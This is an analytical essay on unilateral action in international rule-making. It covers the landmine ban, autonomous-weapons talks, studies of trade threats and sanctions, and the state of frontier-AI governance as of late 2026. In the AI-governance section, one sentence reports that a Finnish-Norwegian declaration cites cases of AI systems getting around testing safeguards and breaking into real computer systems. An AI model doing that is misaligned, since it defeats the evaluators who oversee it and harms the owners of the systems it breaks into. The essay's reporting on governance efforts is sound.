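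Austria wrote the draft, and the supporters met to revise it in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels. In September 1997 they negotiated the final text in Oslo, under rules that allowed two thirds of the participants to make a decision. The United States' conditions included an exception for Korea, a nine-year delay before the main duties applied, and the right to withdraw during a war. The others refused, and the United States withdrew its proposals. Under a consensus rule, it could have blocked the treaty or obtained much of what it wanted.

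According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December 1997. It entered into force in March 1999. Members may never use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their minefields, though they can ask for more time to clear them.

Canada did not create the support for a ban. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of private groups, had been lobbying since 1992, and Belgium had passed a national ban in 1995. Several dozen governments already backed one when they came to Ottawa. In 1997, new governments in Britain and France brought both countries closer to the treaty for reasons unrelated to Canada.

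But those governments had no agreed forum or date, the timing problem Manulak describes, until Axworthy supplied both. The United States and several others preferred to take the subject to the Conference on Disarmament, which never opened negotiations on a mine ban. That is some evidence of what would have happened without him. Canada's invitation thus probably brought a treaty forward by years, and leaving the consensus forum made the treaty much stricter.

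### What the ban changed

In late 2025 the treaty bound 166 countries and 31 had not joined, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), the campaign's annual survey. Lebanon has joined since and five members have left, which leaves 162 countries in the treaty and 35 outside. The treaty has never covered the largest armies. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel* lists China, India, Israel, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia, Syria and the United States among the countries outside it.

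The treaty did change what its members do. The United Nations estimates that more than 55 million landmines have been destroyed since the late 1990s, and more than 30 countries have become free of mines. Some states outside the treaty also changed their behaviour. The United States limited its use of mines for years, although it kept the right to use them in Korea for most of that time. The Trump administration reversed those limits in 2025. Researchers have since found images suggesting that American forces scattered mines over Iran in March 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*. The images show mines designed to destroy vehicles, which the treaty does not ban.

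Casualty figures are harder to interpret. Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, and Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes part of the toll to new use and production. Myanmar had 1,891 of these casualties and Syria 1,602, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The two countries, neither of which belongs to the treaty, account for about half the world total. This could mean that the treaty protects people where it applies, or equally that governments fighting for survival never sign it.

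This selection problem affects any treaty that countries choose to join. Many countries joined because they had no use for mines, so we can't credit the treaty with all their restraint. The 55 million destroyed mines are better evidence of the treaty's effect, because governments had paid for them and might otherwise have kept them in storage. An even better test is whether members keep complying when they have a strong reason to want mines again.

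### Leaving under threat

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 provided that test. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced that they would leave the treaty, citing the threat from Russia. They were the first members to withdraw, and the last exit, Poland's, took effect on 20 February 2026. A member can leave on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice runs out, it must wait until the war ends.

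The five countries are now planning for different needs. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers, and Polish officials have talked about exporting some to allies. Finland plans to produce a million from 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Poland's planned purchase alone equals about a quarter of all the mines the UN counts as destroyed since the late 1990s.

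Ukraine can't withdraw from the treaty because it is at war. It claims to have suspended the treaty until the fighting ends, and has used mines that it prints in plastic and drops from drones. Global Rift reports that Canada, the UN and legal experts reject the claim because the treaty forbids these mines under any circumstances. Other members have not found a way to make Ukraine stop, and few want to punish a country that Russia invaded.

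These exits came after countries on Russia's border began to expect an invasion, which made the ban riskier for them because Russia had never accepted the same limit. Neither Russia nor any other holdout forced them out by demanding it. A treaty that only willing states join leaves its members exposed to the states that stay out, and some members will accept this only while they feel safe. The ban remains in force among the other 162 parties, including Lebanon, which joined during a conflict of its own.

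### Autonomous weapons

Canada's example encouraged others. MAG, a charity that clears mines, describes the mine ban as the inspiration for the Convention on Cluster Munitions, a 2008 treaty on bombs and shells that scatter many smaller explosives. Norway led that process after talks in the same consensus forum stalled. Some governments and campaigners now want to take the same approach to autonomous weapons, systems that can select and attack a target without anyone approving the strike.

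Members of the conventional weapons treaty have discussed these systems since 2014. Existing law requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm, whatever weapon they use. The International Committee of the Red Cross doubts that an army can meet these duties with a weapon whose behaviour it can't predict, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. The Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable systems and on those that target people directly, with limits on the rest. Before the treaty's review conference of November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible text, but not on whether the text should be binding.

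UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of the year. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), relaying the Guardian, reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked the conference to begin negotiations and wanted them finished within a year. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. The existing treaty has 128 parties, and any one of them can block a decision.

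Russia used this power the most. Its procedural objections led to the cancellation of some formal sessions, according to diplomats cited in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Other countries also resisted a binding treaty. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”* lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Americans, unlike the Russians, had at least looked for a text everybody could accept.

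The conference ended before dawn on 21 November with a compromise. Members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus over the next two years (Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). The expert group will recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out that a binding treaty therefore remains possible. But Russia keeps its veto because the instrument requires consensus, so the mandate has only postponed the disagreement that held up this conference.

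Some observers and former military officials think states should prepare for a process outside the consensus forum, according to InfoCom. No government has yet issued an invitation with a date, as Canada did in 1996. There are probably enough votes for such a process. In October, 163 states supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, slightly more than the 158 that voted to adopt the nuclear test ban after India blocked it.

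A treaty banning autonomous weapons without the major powers would help fewer of its members than the mine ban did. A country that joined the mine ban in 1997 could get help clearing its own fields, even though China and Russia stayed out. A country that gives up autonomous weapons gets no comparable benefit unless its possible enemies give them up too. A treaty on frontier AI without the leading powers would have the same problem. Governments that have just left the mine ban because of Russia are unlikely to accept new limits that Russia refuses.

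Members would also find cheating harder to prove. Inspectors can count mines in a warehouse, but a drone may look the same whether or not a person approves its strikes, and its owner can add or remove that approval step with new software. Outside experts often can't tell from public information how much control a person had over a particular attack. Willing states could still agree on a ban that defines the prohibited weapons, stops members from exporting them, and makes autonomous attacks on people less respectable. The ban would limit the main producers only if they chose to restrain themselves without joining, as the United States did with landmines.

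## How often do unilateral moves work, and when are they legitimate?

Historians write about Nixon's gold decision and Canada's deadline for a mine ban because large changes followed, while moves that achieved nothing get far less attention. Eight famous successes would mean a success rate of 80% if governments had tried ten such moves, but only 4% if they had tried two hundred. Estimating the rate therefore requires counting the failures too. Nobody seems to have done this for attempts to reform whole regimes, but researchers have done it for trade threats and economic sanctions, which leave better records.

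### Counting trade threats

Section 301, the American law for punishing foreign trade barriers, is suited to this kind of study because every formal case has a number and a file. *Reciprocity and Retaliation in U.S. Trade Policy* (Elliott and Bayard 1994) assessed the cases concluded between 1975 and 1993. According to the Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes protectionism, Elliott and Bayard could judge 72 cases and counted 35 of them, or 48.6 percent, as successes. A case counted as a success if the United States at least partly achieved its negotiating aims, as when Japan kept its leather quotas but cut tariffs on other American goods. All the cases together may have raised American exports by only 1 percent a year.

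*Determinants and Effectiveness of "Aggressively Unilateral" U.S. Trade Actions* (Elliott and Richardson 1997) extended the sample to 87 cases and sorted the results into four groups. In 12 cases the United States got no agreement, and in 30 it got one that the other government never carried out or later reversed. It got agreement on some of the issues in 34 cases and on substantially all of them in 11. So 45 cases (52 percent) succeeded at least in part, but only 11 (13 percent) succeeded fully. One partial success consisted of Japanese utilities buying some American transformers for field tests.

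Benavente (2010), in *Constraining and supporting effects of the multilateral trading system on U.S. unilateralism*, found a somewhat higher success rate of 59 percent in 117 cases up to 2009, counting 42 partial and 27 large successes. The later cases are not quite comparable because, from 1995 until the first Trump administration, Washington used Section 301 mainly to prepare complaints to the WTO (Schwarzenberg 2020, *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974*).

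A success rate near one half is weaker evidence about American power than it seems. Elliott and Richardson point out that the theory of litigation predicts roughly this result. A foreign government that expects to lose tends to settle before a case begins, and an American company that expects to lose doesn't bring one, so the remaining cases are those either side could win. The files therefore leave out threats that worked without being made and complaints too weak to bring, and Elliott and Richardson can't tell which omission matters more.

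A country was more likely to concede if its exports to the United States made up a larger share of its economy. The estimated chance of success was about 13.5 percentage points higher for a country one standard deviation above the average on this measure. The type of barrier mattered even more. Threats succeeded in 20 of 27 cases about tariffs, quotas and other border measures, but in only 25 of 60 cases about other barriers, such as domestic regulation or services. Publishing a list of goods that the United States would target made no measurable difference, and Elliott and Richardson suggest that public threats may have stiffened resistance.

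Threats succeeded least often when the United States carried them out. According to the Cato Institute, it retaliated in some form in 12 of the cases in the 1994 study and succeeded in 2. This low rate doesn't prove that retaliation made things worse, because the United States retaliated mostly in the hardest cases, where governments had already refused to give in.

### Sanctions for other purposes

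The best-known count of economic sanctions is in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Ann Elliott and Barbara Oegg. The 2007 edition covers 204 attempts since the First World War, most of them by the United States, alone or with allies. It scores each attempt from 1 to 4 on how far the target did what the sender wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. It counts an attempt as a success if the two scores multiply to at least 9. By that measure, about a third of the attempts succeeded. The rate was about half where the sender wanted a modest change of policy, and about 30 percent where it wanted a change of government or another major concession.

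In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes in an earlier edition and accepted only 5. He thought military force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others, and in 8 he found no evidence that the target had conceded. He removed 6 because they were trade disputes, and judged 3 impossible to settle. Elliott replied that Pape expected sanctions to work by themselves, although governments usually combine them with other pressure. The two sides disagree largely about what produced a concession, and they could do so even in a case with one sender, one target and a stated demand.

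Daniel Drezner raised the opposite worry in 2003, that a list of imposed sanctions misses many successes because a sender whose threat works never imposes them. He found that American economic threats worked more often before the United States had carried them out, which is consistent with the poor record of retaliation under Section 301.

Elizabeth DeSombre's *Domestic Sources of International Environmental Policy* (2000) is closer to regime reform, because it studies American attempts to get other countries to adopt American environmental rules. Her sample covered domestic rules on endangered species, air pollution and fisheries, including some that Washington never tried to spread. She counted an attempt as a success if the other country adopted the policy. Her main result is a set of conditions rather than a single success rate. Washington pushed hardest where environmentalists and an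 American industry both wanted foreigners to face the rule, regardless of where the environmental need was greatest. Other countries gave way when they needed the American market and believed the threat. The industry's support made the threat believable, because the industry would gain from shutting out foreign competitors, but it also gave those competitors good reason to suspect protectionism.

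### From one concession to a new regime

Most of these studies measure whether one government changed one policy after another government pressured it. Reforming a regime is usually harder. If a new rule needs the consent of five reluctant governments, and each independently gives way half the time, all five will give way about 3 percent of the time. The odds could be much better if the remaining governments follow once enough others have given way, or if a single holdout is blocking everyone else.

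Even so, the target of a trade threat can often satisfy the sender by buying something or dropping one regulation, and can quietly reverse the concession a few years later. A treaty amendment, by contrast, needs ratification and binds the country's later governments. The counts also don't measure a threat's wider effects. Elliott and Richardson did not try to estimate what Section 301 did to the world trading system. Their figures would not show whether a threat that failed against its target helped to produce the trade court of 1994, or whether one that succeeded damaged the GATT.

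### Who gets to act, and who pays

The link between export dependence and success supports one of the oldest objections to unilateral moves, that only large countries can use them. A country with a small market may have an excellent case but no way to press it. Nauru could set a deadline for seabed mining rules only because a treaty clause allowed it.

The costs may also fall on countries that did little to cause the problem. The European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), which took full legal effect in January 2026, makes importers of steel, cement, aluminium and a few other goods pay for the emissions from producing them. Mozambique, which has contributed very little to global warming, was exporting aluminium to Europe when the EU passed the law.

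When a government acts alone, even for a good purpose, it also makes it easier for others to defend acting alone for bad ones. Latin American governments followed Truman's seabed claim with larger claims of their own, and the EU and Brazil now have retaliation laws that resemble Section 301.

International law reflects these worries but doesn't forbid every unilateral measure. The Rio Declaration of 1992, a statement of principles from the Earth Summit, says states should avoid unilateral action on environmental problems outside their territory and should seek consensus "as far as possible". The UN climate convention of the same year says climate measures, including unilateral ones, should not be a means of arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism, which implies that some unilateral measures are acceptable.

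### The quarrel at COP30

Members of the climate convention fought over the EU's carbon charge at the COP30 conference in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025. Bolivia, speaking for a group that includes China and India, asked for a formal agenda item on trade-restrictive unilateral measures. The group argued that the EU was making poorer countries pay for European climate policy. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own climate target, and richer countries are supposed to lead. European officials answered that the charge complied with WTO rules and only made foreign producers pay the carbon price that European producers already paid.

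The charge does leave other governments a choice. Suppose that making a tonne of steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the European carbon price is €75. Once the EU has finished phasing in the charge in 2034, the importer would owe €150. If the exporting country already charges €20 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the EU would deduct €40 and the importer would owe €110. A government that raises its own carbon price therefore keeps money that would otherwise go to Europe, much as a country can collect the minimum tax itself. India could object that the EU is rewarding one climate policy over others that the Paris Agreement equally allows.

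Brazil moved the dispute into separate consultations. The final decision repeated the convention's sentence on discrimination and scheduled trade dialogues for 2026, 2027 and 2028, with the WTO and two other trade bodies taking part, but it did not require the EU to change anything. Because the conference works by consensus, deadlock protects a unilateral measure once it exists. The EU could block a condemnation of its own law, just as other states can block a global carbon price.

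### The case for acting alone

The lawyer Daniel Bodansky replied to the general objection in *What's So Bad about Unilateral Action to Protect the Environment?* (2000), pointing out that the practical alternative to unilateral action is often no action, rather than the agreement among everyone that critics compare it with. His reply is strong where talks have failed for years, as they had on tanker design, but weaker where states have made a bargain that the mover dislikes. The governments that complained in Belém think the Paris Agreement is such a bargain, while the EU can say that the agreement sets no rule for carbon in traded goods.

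In *Unfriendly Unilateralism* (2014), Monica Hakimi goes further and argues that a state can also help make law by withdrawing benefits from another state, or even by breaking an obligation to it. Such conduct can push states to repair a weak rule or create a missing one, and the law of the sea offers several examples. Lawyers usually tolerate it only as a way to enforce existing law. Her argument explains why they shouldn't treat every unfriendly act as an attack on the legal order, but she accepts that states can abuse the method. Other states can't always tell, when a government first acts, whether it wants to establish a new rule or avoid complying with an existing one.

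Judges can assess a unilateral move by looking at how the government behaved beforehand. A 1989 American law banned shrimp from countries whose boats did not protect sea turtles as well as American boats did. In 1998, after India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the law's purpose but ruled against the way Washington had applied it. The United States had negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas and given Caribbean exporters three years to adapt, while Asian exporters got four months and no serious talks. Washington then offered to negotiate and accepted other methods that protected turtles equally well. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban, even though the United States and the Asian countries had not agreed on a treaty. Under that ruling, a government must make a genuine effort to negotiate but doesn't have to wait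 until the others agree.

### Measures designed to lapse

In *EU Climate Change Unilateralism* (2012), Joanne Scott and Lavanya Rajamani describe the EU's approach in its aviation law as contingent, because the EU offered exemptions and was ready to revise the law if governments reached a global agreement. A measure like this is less open to the complaint about bullying, since the other states can end it by making a rule together.

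But Scott and Rajamani argued that, besides promising to give way, the EU had to respect the principle that richer countries should carry more of the burden, and that its law did too little to respect it. A government can meet that objection by exempting the poorest countries, accepting weaker measures from them as equivalent, or spending the revenue on them.

The wording of the release clause also matters. If a law charges €70 a tonne and lapses as soon as any global price exists, the others can end the charge by adopting a price of €5. The mover can prevent this by stating in advance the minimum price a global rule must set and the share of emissions it must cover. The mover will usually still decide whether the rule is good enough, so the others may want an outside body to judge. A fixed expiry date is simpler but gives holdouts a reason to wait for it.

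### Does legitimacy make a threat work better?

Pelc (2010), in *Constraining Coercion?*, tested whether threats that look illegitimate are less likely to win concessions. He studied American trade measures from 1975 to 2000 and classed a threat as illegitimate if the United States acted alone when it could have used the procedures of the GATT or, later, the WTO. After controlling for the material pressure on the target, he found that illegitimacy reduced the likelihood of a concession by more than 34 percent.

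Pelc's explanation is that a government that gives way to a complaint under agreed rules shows others that it respects those rules, while one that gives way to a bare threat shows that threats work on it and can expect more of them. He found that targets that resisted illegitimate measures were 25 percent less likely to face similar ones over the next five years, so resistance had a practical benefit even for a government that cared nothing about the principle.

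However, Washington chose the route, and that choice could explain some of the difference. Officials had more reason to take clear violations to the GATT, and such cases are easier to win by any method. But Benavente also found that taking a dispute to the GATT or WTO made success under Section 301 more likely, especially in the early stages, before a panel had ruled. An accused government may settle while it is unsure of the outcome. Once it has lost and still refuses to comply, the ruling gives it little new reason to change.

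Pelc's measure is also narrow. It captures whether the United States bypassed an available procedure, but not whether its demand was fair or who bore the burden. Sykes defended threats mainly where a government couldn't get an impartial ruling, and Pelc's finding doesn't count against those threats. Good design has limits too. The EU's aviation law had a release clause, but China and the United States still treated the law as illegitimate. The governments that would have to concede make their own judgments about legitimacy, and they have an interest in judging harshly.

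The penalty that Pelc measured may be smaller today, because it depends on the mover bypassing a working procedure, and the WTO no longer reliably offers one. A country that threatens tariffs can now argue, with some justification, that going through the WTO would not resolve its complaint. The United States can argue this too, although it did more than anyone else to block that procedure.

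## Where do international rules on frontier AI stand, and who is holding them up?

The first treaty devoted to artificial intelligence, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, barely applies to the companies that build frontier models. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, opened the convention for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three from Council members, to take effect.

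Parties to the convention must ensure that public authorities, and companies working for them, use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For other companies, each party can either apply the same duties or choose its own "other appropriate measures". The convention excludes national defence and lets a party exempt activities that protect its national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet in use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights. A government could therefore probably comply while a company on its territory trained a model that no outsider had examined. Parties report to one another on how they carry out the convention, but there are no international inspectors.

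### Panels, summits and pledges

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies to deal with civilian AI, neither of which can oblige a state or a company to do anything. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts, who summarise the evidence but may not prescribe policy. It released its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a series of meetings where governments exchange views. The first two were scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

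Governments have also held a series of AI summits, which have produced only voluntary commitments. The United States and China signed the declaration at the first, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. At Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those levels. The consensus among governments broke down in Paris in February 2025. China, France and India were among the first 61 countries to sign a statement calling for "open" and "inclusive" AI, but the United States and Britain refused, as Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris* reported. US Vice President JD Vance warned there that too much regulation could kill the industry.

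Technical cooperation has lasted better. A network of government institutes compares ways of testing advanced models. Its ten members include the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU, but not China. In late 2025 the members replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in the network's name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science" and made Britain its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations*.

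Governments have principles and regular meetings on frontier AI, but no procedure for adopting a binding rule on it. Strictly speaking, no regime has stalled, because states have never begun negotiating one. The situation resembles the continental shelf in 1945 more than the GATT in the 1980s, when negotiators had years of drafts to work from. A government that acted alone on AI today could not demand that others adopt an existing draft, because there is none.

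### Three declarations in eight weeks

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The text (reproduced in President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026) cites recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and broke into real computer systems. The leaders ask companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

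Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison suggests that the proposal has far to go, since Washington and Moscow both backed the nuclear agency when it began work in 1957, while the first 22 signatories of the Call came from 20 other countries and the European Commission. The signatories did not name any thresholds.

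Two days later the UN Security Council discussed AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the council that badly managed AI could endanger all of humanity, and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that people could lose control of their future. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, rejected any centralised international control, according to *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion article in The Indian Express.

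President Emmanuel Macron of France then brought governments and developers together on 9 November to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, lists six governments that signed: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google or Meta. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign.

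The Paris Call is more specific than the Finnish and Norwegian text. In the Élysée's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the evaluations would cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and that a public repository would hold the non-sensitive results. According to the same article, developers promised ways to shut their systems down. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer liability rules for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

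None of this is binding. The text sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks teeth. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable or penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that he agreed with everything in the statement but expected it to fail without regulators to follow it up. The statement's defenders could answer that comparable test results would be useful even without a treaty, because any later treaty would need them. That depends on whether the companies publish unfavorable results.

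In mid-November the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration. They agreed to protect the AI supply chain by preventing theft and smuggling of sensitive technology and by guarding ports, energy and computer networks, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). They made no comparable promise to test models or limit what developers build. All ten belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group formed in December 2025 to reduce dependence on suppliers that could use their position as leverage. Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics call the group non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States.

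No government appears on the first lists of signatories for all three declarations.

| Government | Call for Control | Paris Call | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | No | Yes |
| China | No | No | No |
| European Commission | Yes | No | No |
| France | No | Yes | No |
| Britain, India, South Korea, Israel, Qatar | No | No | Yes |
| Japan | No | Sources differ | Yes |
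| Canada, Finland, Norway, Netherlands, Bahrain | Yes | Yes | No |
| Australia, Singapore, United Arab Emirates | Yes | No | Yes |

Absence from a declaration does not always mean refusal. The Élysée invited only some governments to its meeting, and both the Call for Control and the Paris Call are still open to new signatories. But none of the three declarations gives Washington or Beijing more to lose by refusing binding rules.

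### What Trump and Xi agreed

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have dealt with each other separately. After President Xi Jinping met Trump in September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

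By mid-November the channel was still not working, and the two governments relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent said they would use talks at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share methods of testing advanced systems, according to VOA.

Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Bessent later told CNBC that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks contains this. In November 2024 the White House had published a narrower understanding between President Joe Biden and Xi, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new one would cover far more, but a treasury secretary's account of a private conversation is much weaker than the public promise that bound France to end its atmospheric tests. Neither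 army could tell from Bessent's account what it had to change, because "involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike or only that an officer switched the system on.

### What the main governments want

Trump's public position has been consistent. He told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). He repeated the point in Shenzhen, though he added that the technology needs watching. His administration relies on a voluntary accord with the large developers at home, and abroad it wants secure supply chains and a way to keep an AI accident from becoming a military crisis.

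China's position is less clear. It regulates AI tightly at home, favours UN-centred governance, and has proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which many developing countries find attractive. Its foreign ministry responded to the San Francisco Declaration by opposing "closed, exclusive groupings". But China signed neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Call, and its general support for the UN doesn't commit it to letting foreigners inspect Chinese laboratories.

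The EU's AI Act already sets binding rules for frontier models, and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, signed the Call for Control. For the EU, a global rule would mostly extend to other countries what companies must already do in Europe.

Britain has moved the most. It refused to sign the 2025 Paris statement partly because it found the text too vague on global governance and national security, according to The Independent's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He cited a letter from the government's AI Security Institute, which was "highly uncertain" but thought AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham calls for international agreement on human control, openness about risks, independent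 checks on developers, and public benefit in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

The middle powers want both oversight of frontier AI and access to it. In June the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, and the company took the models offline. Macron was glad that American officials recognised the danger but called the response "strictly nationalist", according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). Governments that fear losing access to American models have a reason to stay on good terms with Washington, which may be why Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both the Call for Control and the San Francisco Declaration. The National, an Emirati newspaper, presented its country's many commitments as a response to the breadth of the problem, which may also be true.

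### Why there is no binding rule

The lack of a forum is a smaller obstacle to international rules on frontier AI than it seems. The General Assembly can open treaty negotiations by a vote, and the Security Council can impose duties on every state without a treaty. In 2004, for example, the Council's Resolution 1540 required all governments to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. The Council could in principle order governments to test frontier models, but the United States and China can each veto such an order. If both countries wanted a rule, they could find a forum for it within months.

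A lack of verification is a more serious obstacle. Inspectors could probably find the large data centres used for training, and they could attend tests before a model's release. It would be much harder for them to check how a company uses a model internally, or how people use one that anybody can download. China's downloadable models already run applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the British institute also warned that "current safety techniques have significant limitations". Even an honest inspection, therefore, might not show that a model was safe.

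The autumn of 2026 brought many vague commitments, as Fearon expects when nobody could enforce a deal. But Trump objects to the controls themselves, a position similar to the Reagan administration's on nuclear testing. Better verification might still help indirectly, because Trump has made beating China a priority and American restraint would look less risky if Washington could check that Beijing was holding back too.

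The governments that want rules haven't agreed on them either. They favour thresholds but haven't specified them, and no government appears to have circulated a treaty text. By contrast, when Canada invited states to ban landmines, Austria was ready to write a draft. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the Paris meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, which would make a common standard harder to draft.

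American refusal is the best-documented obstacle and probably the most important, since any rule that excluded American developers would leave out much of frontier AI development. China's refusal is less certain, because nobody has presented it with a specific text that the United States would also accept. China may not want the rules either, and may be content to let the United States take the blame for blocking them.

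Some critics think a treaty is the wrong aim for now. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that negotiating one would take years while companies carried on. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, with prison or fines in the billions for those responsible. The UN's experience with cybersecurity talks supports his worry about time. Experts first met in 2004 and produced eleven voluntary norms in 2015. The talks deadlocked in 2017, then split into two competing tracks, and the permanent body that followed still can't make binding rules.

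### The dates ahead

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, called for international "red lines" on AI by the end of 2026, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. That deadline is close, and governments have not agreed on any binding ones. The signatories had no power to summon governments to a conference or impose consequences for missing the deadline.

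Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027, and the UN's Global Dialogue is due to meet in New York the same year. Britain will chair the G20, and Andy Burnham wants its leaders to agree on a "Manchester Compact" at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* reports that the AI Security Institute will publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham has admitted that the world can't wait until the Manchester summit to act.

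The British plan would give governments the common date that Manulak thinks reform requires, in a group that includes the United States and China. But G20 leaders decide by consensus, and their declarations are not binding. Trump could keep mandatory testing out of the compact by refusing to sign, and Burnham would then have to choose between a weaker text and a separate agreement among willing governments.

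## Could one government's move lead to binding rules on frontier AI?

Burnham's summit is almost a year away, and a government that wants binding rules sooner could act alone. It could require safety tests for access to its market, withhold chips or models that others need, slow its own developers, or write a treaty with whoever is willing to sign. The European Union has already done the first with its AI Act, though it passed the law to regulate its own market rather than to obtain a treaty.

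### What Europe requires of developers

*What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) notes that the AI Act, as an EU regulation, binds companies directly, including those based outside the EU. A developer that places a general-purpose model on the European market must document the model, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

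The Act places heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk." It presumes a model poses such a risk if training it took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about 29 days to perform that many. The European Commission is reviewing the threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing it, or of learning that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attackers.

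These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to a guide to the Act by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access to the model.

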